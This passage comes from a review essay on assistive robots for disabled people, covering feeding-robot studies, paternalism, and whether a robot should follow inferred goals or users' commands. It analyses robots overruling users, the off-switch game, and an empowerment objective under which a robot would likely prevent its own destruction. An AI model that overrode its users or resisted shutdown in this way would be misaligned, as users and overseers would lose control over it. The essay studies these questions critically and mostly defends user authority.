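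The best reply is that overruling someone is not always a sign of prejudice. María might have another stroke, and her memory problems could affect her judgement. Ghosh and colleagues themselves accept that good care can involve overriding a person's decisions, as when someone with dementia is in danger. Relatives have interests too. Maitland describes a patient who insists on going home but assumes that her daughter, a single mother with a full-time job, will help whenever she is needed.

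This reply justifies some interventions, but not treating physical impairment as evidence of poor judgement. According to Maitland, Collopy thought that safety should be weighed against a person's other values, using solid predictions of harm instead of the worst case imaginable. Maitland also describes an 88-year-old widow with heart failure whose six children worried about the stairs to her apartment. The widow refused to move, but agreed to wear an alert button and to use the stairs only when one of her children was there. María might similarly accept a robot that contacted her son only if she fell and didn't respond. However, some critics consider this kind of negotiation coercive, and a user who depends on relatives may find it hard to refuse them.

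The definition of robot-mediated paternalism also seems too broad, because it covers any action meant to benefit users who don't know its purpose. Under this definition, a robotic arm that smooths out a tremor without telling the user would be paternalistic, and so would many forms of shared autonomy. Few drivers understand their anti-lock brakes, yet hardly anyone feels insulted by them. A better test for ableism might be whether designers would make the same decision for a non-disabled user. They would probably limit how hard a robot could press on anyone's face, but they might not let it choose lunch for a non-disabled person.

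Ghosh and colleagues make a conceptual argument, which they plan to turn into a checklist for designers. They don't measure how often robots behave this way. Another remedy is to involve disabled people before anyone decides what the robot is for. In a project that Savage and Curran (2023) describe, discussion began with what robots could do in daily life and moved on to disability identity and rights. The ethical questions included who controls a robot's design, its purpose and the personal data it collects.

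### What people who need help with eating want

*Design Principles for Robot-Assisted Feeding in Social Contexts* (Nanavati, Alves-Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people who rely on caregivers to eat. They were aged 18 to 58, eight were men, two lived in care facilities, and none had used a feeding robot. A community researcher on the team, who was paralysed from the neck down, led the online interviews and found most of the participants through people he knew. Participants watched nine one-minute videos of a robot feeding someone at a family meal, on a date and at brunch. In some videos the robot worked properly, and in others it made embarrassing mistakes.

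Most of the users disliked the idea of a feeding robot deciding when to offer a bite or which food to pick up. They most often wanted to call for each bite with a button, because it was discreet and less likely to fail than a camera or microphone. A 58-year-old man with multiple sclerosis called automatic timing "restrictive" and said that giving the command put him in control. He wanted to tell the robot when to act, and it would still do all the moving after he pressed the button.

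Some participants wanted to decide less. A 30-year-old man with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles, was happy for his wife to cut up his food. He would then say "give me a bite" and let the robot pick up whatever was available. But he wanted to choose the bite size, because large bites could make him choke. The community researcher didn't mind the robot "doing a lot of the thinking" as long as he chose the food. He would also let it set the pace, since he was used to caregivers doing that. His answer may reflect what he had learned to put up with as much as what he wanted.

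These reactions to videos may not predict how people feel about a real robot. The automatic robot in the video waited for the user to stop talking, and participants worried that it would feed them while they were listening to someone. But the two disabled people who later used the sensor-timed robot at home were happy with its timing.

Several participants liked the idea of a feeding robot mainly because they would need a caregiver less. A 42-year-old man with muscular dystrophy said he wouldn't have to depend on his caregiver as much and might feel more independent. Others described what depending on a caregiver was like. One woman said that telling a caregiver how much food to put on the fork would take up the whole conversation. One man felt pressure to chew faster when a caregiver held the next bite in front of him. Another said he would be less self-conscious about a robot feeding him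 than about giving a caregiver commands.

In the independent living movement's model, disabled people keep control over decisions by directing another person's help. This is a problem at meals, at least, because directing someone takes talking and attention and can be embarrassing. Someone may prefer a robot because it is easier to direct, even if it can carry out fewer instructions.

Nanavati and colleagues report that participants wanted the robot and caregiver to work as a team, even if the robot meant they needed the caregiver less. One man was content for his mother to cut his steak if the robot then fed it to him, and he liked the idea that his companion could eat at the same time. Another already enjoyed taking turns to eat with the person feeding him. A woman who had never been able to share food in the usual way wanted her robot to feed her friends. These participants valued the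 robot partly for what it would do for their relationships, which is consistent with the interdependence view.

In an earlier study, *A Community-Centered Design Framework for Robot-Assisted Feeding Systems*, Bhattacharjee, Cabrera and colleagues (2019) joined five wheelchair users and five caregivers for a meal in an assisted-living community. They interviewed both groups and showed them a video of a feeding robot. They also surveyed 15 experts, including occupational therapists.

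One of the five wheelchair users said being fed made them feel like a child, and two were embarrassed to ask for help. The experts and caregivers mostly thought independence would be one of a feeding robot's greatest benefits. But one caregiver pointed out that people talk and laugh while she feeds them, and some experts worried that a robot could leave users isolated. The wheelchair users varied in how much they wanted to decide. Two said they only sometimes chose their next bite, so a robot that required a choice every time would make them decide more often than they do now.

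### Feeling autonomous with little choice

In a more recent study, disabled people used a real robot but had little say in how the meal went. For *Relational autonomy with robots* (2026), Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà observed nine patients, aged 52 to 86, in a Barcelona hospital that specialises in geriatric and palliative care. All had severe difficulty moving their upper bodies. Each ate a snack on five days with a modified Obi, a commercial feeding robot. Three patients pressed a button for each step, three controlled the robot by looking at it and opening their mouths, and three used a version that also talked and could prompt them to keep eating.

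The researchers noticed no clear difference between the versions, but three people used each version, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. All the patients had to eat a dairy dessert, at first only skimmed yoghurt, because custard and rice pudding fell off the spoon. One man who asked for custard was given yoghurt. A roboticist spent about 20 minutes setting up the arm each day, sometimes with more than seven people waiting in the room, and the robot then took at least ten minutes to deliver half to three quarters of a pot.

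In interviews, patients rated the robot's effect on their autonomy and well-being very positively, although it gave them little decisional autonomy because they chose neither the food nor the conditions. Vallès-Peris and colleagues explain the ratings through relational autonomy, the idea that people become able to act through the people and technologies that support them. On this view, the patients trusted the network that cared for them, and the robot became part of that network. One patient said that using it was "a bit like being part of the robot yourself".

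There are simpler explanations. Patients who spent most of the day in bed suddenly had visitors, including a hospital director who came to greet a man who was usually alone. They may have enjoyed the company or wanted to be polite, and the interviewers asked them directly how the robot had helped their autonomy. One patient said they didn't like the robot, then agreed that it was good and said they had liked everything about the experience. This patient also said, when asked what to tell other patients, that eating on one's own was better than anything else.

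Relational autonomy may still describe some people's experience. Another man in the study was calm about staff feeding him and mostly wanted them to be comfortable. But these patients reported more autonomy while making almost no decisions, so researchers also need to record which decisions users could make and what happened when they wanted something else.

The two people who programmed Jenamani's feeding robot at home also reported more control, but they had many more decisions to make.

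### Studies with non-disabled participants

Many of the experiments on preference recruited people who would never need the robot. They can use their own hands again when the session ends, so choosing between steering and assistance affects only how they spend an hour. A disabled user may compare the robot with waiting for a caregiver or going without help, and so might welcome any robot that works, however it divides control between them.

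Disabled users also have a different experience of help. People who have often been overruled might resent a robot that overrides their steering more than a student would, or they might mind it less, like the community researcher who was used to others setting the pace. Researchers therefore can't correct for the difference by assuming that disabled people want slightly more or slightly less control than the people they tested. In Gopinath's study, the four injured participants and the uninjured ones changed the assistance in opposite directions.

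Experiments with non-disabled people are useful for finding software faults or checking whether users notice a change in assistance. But they are a weak basis for choosing a default assistance level for people with tetraplegia, or for claiming that disabled users prefer to keep control.

Interviews with disabled people also have limits. They help researchers discover what people care about, but not estimate how many people care about it. Even if ten interviewees were a random sample, about a quarter of the population could hold a view that none of them expressed (0.74 to the tenth power is about 0.05). And the samples are rarely random, since researchers often recruit through personal contacts, as Nanavati and colleagues did.

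### Why people give up devices

Researchers know less about why people stop using assistive robots than about what people like about them in trials. Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported in 2019 that commercial feeding robots had not gained wide acceptance. A distributor of one of these robots, Obi, blamed this partly on how little it could do by itself. The most common problem was that users bit the spoon hard, it fell off, and their impairments prevented them from putting it back.

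The hospital team in Barcelona attached the feeding robot's spoon with a magnet so that it would come off in a collision. This made the robot safer, and staff were always there to put the spoon back. But someone alone at home could be left unable to finish dinner, so a person who bought the robot to eat without a caregiver would still need one nearby.

In this example, the robot did too little, which counts against the idea that people reject assistive robots mainly because the robots take over. But this is one distributor's impression, without figures, and people who stopped using the robot for other reasons may never have contacted the distributor.

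Giving up a robot doesn't always mean it failed. Someone might stop using a feeding robot because they would rather eat with their partner's help, which is an independent choice in the independent living movement's sense. It is different if they stop because nobody will repair the robot or their caregivers don't have time to set it up. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to find former owners and ask what they use now, who decided on the change, and whether they would take the robot back.

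## Should a robot follow the inferred goal or the user's commands?

A robot that infers its user's goal will sometimes receive a command that doesn't fit. It then has to follow either the command or its own estimate. According to Farhadi and colleagues, many systems keep a probability for each possible goal and choose the actions that best advance the likely ones. The argument for doing this is simple:

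1. The robot can estimate the user's goal.
2. Reaching that goal is what the user wants.
3. So the robot should reach it as efficiently as it can.

On this view, a push on the joystick is evidence about the goal, not an instruction. If the robot has inferred with high confidence that the user wants the cup on the right, a push to the left lowers that confidence slightly, but the arm still goes right.

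### Can the robot know the goal?

Chen and colleagues point out that users may switch goals partway through a task or give commands unrelated to it. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) warns that a wrong model of how the user behaves can reduce both performance and the user's authority.

One reply is that inference is getting better. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), 12 people compared a new system that infers goals with direct teleoperation and older kinds of assistance. Eleven preferred the new system, and one preferred direct teleoperation. Participants complained that one older system resisted their input and that another kept interrupting them with wrong guesses. So at least some resistance to help comes from bad guesses.

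Another reply is that the robot can hold back when it is unsure, as *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) recommends. But a robot can also be sure of the wrong goal, as the spoon example showed.

### Is reaching the goal enough?

Even a robot that guesses the goal correctly has to choose how to help. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, give the example of someone trying to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could clear a path, or it could pick the person up and carry them. Either way, the person can reach the goal, but only clearing a path lets them walk there. In the *Robot Trajectron V2* experiment, participants similarly complained that a robot approached the goal in ways they didn't want.

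A defender of the argument can reply that the robot defined the goal too narrowly, and that the user wanted to reach the end of the hallway on foot, or to grasp the cup slowly and by the handle. This is reasonable, but detailed goals are harder to infer than simple ones, which weakens the claim that the robot can estimate them. And if the user's goal is to do the steering, the robot can't achieve it for them.

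### Adding control to the objective

Engineers can also accept that control matters and include it in what the robot optimises. Suppose a task takes 40 − 20α seconds, so full assistance halves the time, and losing control feels as bad to the user as losing wα² seconds. The number w says how much this user minds. The robot should then minimise

total cost = 40 − 20α + wα²

The cost is lowest at α = 10 ÷ w, where its slope is zero, or at α = 1 if w is below 10.

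| Assistance level (α) | Time | Total cost if w = 10 | Total cost if w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 s | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 30 s | 32.5 | 35 |
| 1 | 20 s | 30 | 40 |

The best level of assistance is 1 (full assistance) for the user with w = 10 and 0.5 for the user with w = 20. For the second user, full assistance is no better than none, because the loss of control cancels out the time saved. But both users take the same time at every level, so an engineer who had only the task data would choose full assistance for both. Collecting more of the same data wouldn't reveal that this is the wrong choice for the second user.

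w has to come from the users. One way to get it is to let them choose α and calculate w from that choice, so someone who settles on 0.4 has a w of 25. But a user who leaves α at a default of 0.5, as in the study by Collier and colleagues, would appear to have a w of 20 even if they didn't care at all.

The best level also depends on how the discomfort of losing control grows with α. If losing control felt as bad as losing cα seconds, the best level would be 1 for anyone with c below 20 and 0 for anyone with c above 20, and nobody would want a level in between. Collier's participants lost most of their sense of agency between levels 0.25 and 0.75, which fits neither formula very well.

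Engineers can answer the complaint that they ignore control by adding it to the robot's objective, provided they can measure how much each person values it. The experiments on the intrinsic value of control suggest that this value varies widely between people and may be negative for some.

### Authority as a right

A more basic objection is that control authority is a right, so a robot should not take it away to save time. In the formula, the best α is the time that full assistance saves divided by 2w. If a software update raises that saving from 20 seconds to 30, the best α for the user with w = 20 rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The robot then takes more control because it has become faster, even though the user values control as much as before.

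If authority is a right, being faster doesn't entitle the robot to more control. An employer still decides when dinner is served, even if the cook knows a quicker schedule. The user may still choose full assistance, as long as they can take back control. So this objection is about who sets α, and it doesn't imply that α should be low.

A user's right to choose how much the robot helps has limits, especially when other people could get hurt. The robot also needs a default level of help for when the user hasn't yet chosen one. A formula is a sensible way to set that default or to suggest a change, but it doesn't justify refusing when the user wants a different level. A designer who takes the user's right seriously would build the robot so that it can't refuse.

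### When a disobedient robot does better

The case for sometimes disobeying is strongest when people make mistakes. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, analyse a robot that receives a series of orders and can follow each one or do something else. The person knows how much they value each feature of an outcome, such as speed or safety. The robot doesn't know, but it can learn from the orders. The person usually orders the best action and makes more mistakes when the options are close in value:

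probability of ordering an action ∝ e^(value of the action ÷ β)

A person with β near zero almost never errs, while one with a very large β orders almost at random.

Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model of the person is correct, acting on its best estimate of their preferences is on average at least as good as always obeying, and better unless the person never makes mistakes. The robot can do better than an obedient one only by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run it follows only the orders that are best for the person. The more mistakes the person makes, the larger this advantage can eventually become, but the robot also learns more slowly because the orders are less informative.

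The result reverses when the model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose three cups stand 20, 40 and 70 cm away, and the robot's model includes only distance. The user always orders the middle cup because it is their favourite. Someone who likes short distances would want the near cup and someone who likes long ones would want the far cup, so no preference about distance makes the middle cup the best. The robot therefore concludes that the user slightly prefers short distances and keeps ordering the wrong cup by mistake. It brings the near cup every time, when obeying the order would have been right every time.

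In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots obeyed too little when their model of the user's preferences was missing features, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. When the model had irrelevant extra features, robots obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than the always-obedient ones. So a designer who is unsure what users care about should include too many features rather than too few.

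The robot can also test its model. In the simulations, it obeyed the first ten orders and checked whether it would have followed each one if that order had been its only evidence about the person. A robot with the right features should nearly always pass this check. If the robot fails too often, it keeps obeying. The robot with the three cups would fail immediately.

But the proof counts only the value of the robot's action, regardless of whether the person ordered it or the robot overruled them. If being overruled is itself unpleasant, the robot should disobey only when the expected improvement outweighs that unpleasantness. Even without considering this, Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now, because a robot's model of a person is bound to be wrong in some ways.

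### Why uncertainty favours deference

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a robot designed to help would let a person stop it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow or stop it.

Suppose a robot is about to clear away a plate. Clearing it is worth +10 if the user has finished eating and −10 if not, and stopping the robot is worth 0. If the robot is 60% sure that the user has finished, clearing the plate at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Waiting for the user's answer is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average if the user always answers correctly, because they will stop the robot whenever it is wrong. The table also shows the results if the user answers wrongly 20% of the time.

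| Robot's confidence that the user has finished | Act at once | Wait, user never errs | Wait, user errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

A robot loses nothing by waiting for a user who never errs, however confident it is. But if the user sometimes errs and the stakes are equal, as they are here, the robot should act at once when its confidence is higher than the user's accuracy, here 80%. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a similar result: when people are not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want.

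Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is too uncertain defers more but is less useful, because it becomes worse at choosing what to do.

For assistive robots, it matters why users make errors. The researchers argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch, but they say this argument wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, whose reasoning isn't in question. A robot that sees only button presses may not be able to tell a physical slip from a mistake in reasoning. If a tremor makes someone press the wrong button 20% of the time, the model would have the robot overrule them as readily as it would a person who is confused. The user with a tremor needs a better button or a second chance to answer, rather than a robot that follows fewer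 of their commands.

The game also doesn't support the idea that the user has a right to decide. The robot defers because the user's answer is useful information, so it has no reason to ask once it has learned enough.

### Helping without guessing the goal

Some researchers avoid the choice between commands and inferred goals by having the robot increase what the user is able to do. They measure this with a quantity from information theory called empowerment, which describes how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. In the simplest case, when every action has a certain result,

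empowerment = log₂ (number of different situations the person can reach)

Someone who can reach two situations has 1 bit of empowerment, and someone who can reach four has 2 bits. If a robot that controls several doors infers the wrong goal, it may open only the wrong one. A robot that maximises empowerment opens every door that leads somewhere new, but leaves shut any that are too small for the person or lead to the same place as an open door.

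Du and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation. A person stood in the middle of a grid, surrounded by four blocks that only the robot could move. The table shows the results of 100 trials with each approach.

| Robot's method | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidate goals including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Goal inference, two candidate goals, right one missing | 55% | 3.3 |
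| Goal inference, every space a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference was best when the robot had a short and correct list of goals. Otherwise, the robot sometimes put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no new evidence, and neither made further progress. The empowerment method avoided this but took longer.

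Twenty people then tried to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of two software copilots. Both copilots earned a reward for successful landings, but neither was given the landing site's location. One also earned a bonus for keeping the craft in states from which it could reach widely different positions. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with the other (p < 0.0001). They also rated their control higher with it (4.7 out of 7, compared with 3.6), but that difference wasn't significant after correction for the number of questions.

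The copilot helped mostly by making the craft slower and steadier, and participants said this gave them less control over its sideways movement. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot kept the craft hovering instead of letting it land, because landing rules out every other option. A robot that only maximised its user's options might likewise not pour the last of the milk, because the user could then no longer save it for later.

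*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) made the idea practical for more complex tasks. Its method measures how much the actions a person actually takes affect the future, instead of how much their actions could affect it in theory. The tests involved no real people. In one kitchen of a cooking game, a simulated cook scored 91 with this assistant, 69 with one that acted at random and 39 with one that inferred the cook's aims.

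The paper also proves that more empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum for how well people do on average, but the proof assumes that their goals are spread evenly over all possible outcomes, and real goals aren't. In the paper's example, a couple want a child even though having one would leave them with fewer choices of holiday, and a good assistant shouldn't discourage them.

### Newer empowerment methods

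In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to software that suggests code while a programmer types. They trained the assistant to complete only easily predicted text and to stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. In a double-blind study, 14 of 18 people said they would rather use it than an ordinary assistant, even though it made 38% fewer suggestions. (The reported p-value of 0.015 is one-sided. A two-sided test gives about 0.03.) A robotic arm could similarly carry the gripper along the part of the path that leads to both cups and stop where the user has to choose.

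Empowering one person can take control away from another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated an assistant helping one person while another moved around the same small grid. The second person lost influence in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do and what it was trained for. The highest figure came from an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the other person in place. The version closest to a home robot had a body and could push or pull blocks. With that version, the second person lost influence in 61% of layouts when the assistant inferred the user's goal and 56% when it aimed to empower the user, which was not a significant difference. For a disabled user, the other person might be a carer trying to use the same kitchen.

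*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a measure of a person's power that also counts how reliably they can get what they want. If delays are ignored, power is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the squared probabilities of reaching each goal. A user who can certainly get either of two drinks has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. A user who has a 50% chance of getting whichever of four drinks they choose has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. A robot with this objective would therefore favor a few options that work over many that often fail.

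They prove that in simple situations such a robot would ask for confirmation of an order, but would then obey it. It would usually let people pause it, but would probably prevent them from destroying it, because they would permanently lose its help. A disabled person who has decided to get rid of a robot might not find this reassuring.

Heitzig and Potham also try to protect people who have little power, citing the idea of minimal individual rights. One setting in their formula controls how strong this protection is. With the setting at 3, no gain to seven other people who each have one bit of power can justify taking away one person's last bit, but a large enough gain to eight can. The formula still trades one person's power against other people's, though much more cautiously than the formula with w. They mention that designers could instead use power as a constraint, for example by forbidding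 the robot to reduce it, but warn that the robot might then find no permissible action.

### A wheelchair heading for a stair

If someone steers a powered wheelchair toward the top of a staircase, almost every approach would have the chair brake. The user is very unlikely to want to fall, a fall would remove most of their options, and it could injure someone below. If a needless stop wastes 5 seconds and a fall leads to at least a day (86,400 seconds) in hospital, the confidence threshold from the discussion of wrong guesses is at most 5 ÷ (86,400 + 5), or about 0.006%, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of a stair is enough reason to stop. The system in *Robot Trajectron V2* works somewhat like this, giving little help in open space and more when a collision is close.

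The approaches differ in what happens after the chair brakes. A chair that brakes this readily will often do so unnecessarily, for example by mistaking a ramp for a stair. If it relies only on its own estimate, the user is stuck at the top of the ramp. If it explains why it stopped and lets the user continue slowly after a deliberate second command, the user loses a few seconds. A fixed limit may still be justified when the chair can detect a stair with certainty, if designers would set the same limit for non-disabled users.

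### A tired user making slips

Now suppose someone orders tea or coffee from a robot by pressing one of two buttons. They want tea nine mornings out of ten, but when they are tired they press the wrong button 20% of the time. If they press "coffee", the probability that they want coffee is

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 31%

A robot that acts on the more likely goal therefore brings tea whichever button the user presses. It could also ask the user to confirm each order, and start again if the two answers differ. If slips are independent, the two answers agree on the right drink 64% of the time and on the wrong one 4% of the time, so the final order is right 94% of the time (64 ÷ 68).

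| Robot | Right when the user wants tea | Right when the user wants coffee | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Acts on the likelier goal | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Asks for confirmation | 94% | 94% | 94% |

A robot that follows the inferred goal succeeds more often on average than one that obeys commands, but its user can never have coffee, a problem that the overall success rate doesn't show. Asking the user works better than either approach, although it takes about three presses per order instead of one, which is a real burden for someone who is tired. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, with a 10% error rate, a single confirmation is also the best choice.

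Asking for confirmation doesn't work for steering, because users don't want to approve every joystick movement. The robot can reasonably smooth out small jerks without asking, since they are rarely deliberate. Users should know about the smoothing and be able to turn it off.

### A user who chooses the slow way

Suppose a wheelchair user takes a longer route to the kitchen because it passes a window onto the garden. A robot that infers the kitchen as the goal will treat each push toward the window as poor steering and correct it. If its model has no feature for the view, more evidence won't help, just as it didn't with the favourite cup. Adding a penalty for lost control would reduce the corrections only if the penalty reflected how much this user minds them, which journey times don't measure.

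An empowerment-based robot has no particular reason to prefer the short route, but it might steer the user away from a narrow passage just because it leads to fewer places.

The selective help tested by Kille and colleagues comes closer to handling this case because it fades in the middle of the route, but it would still resist a new detour that began at the door. A wheelchair that follows the joystick handles the case correctly without any information about the garden.
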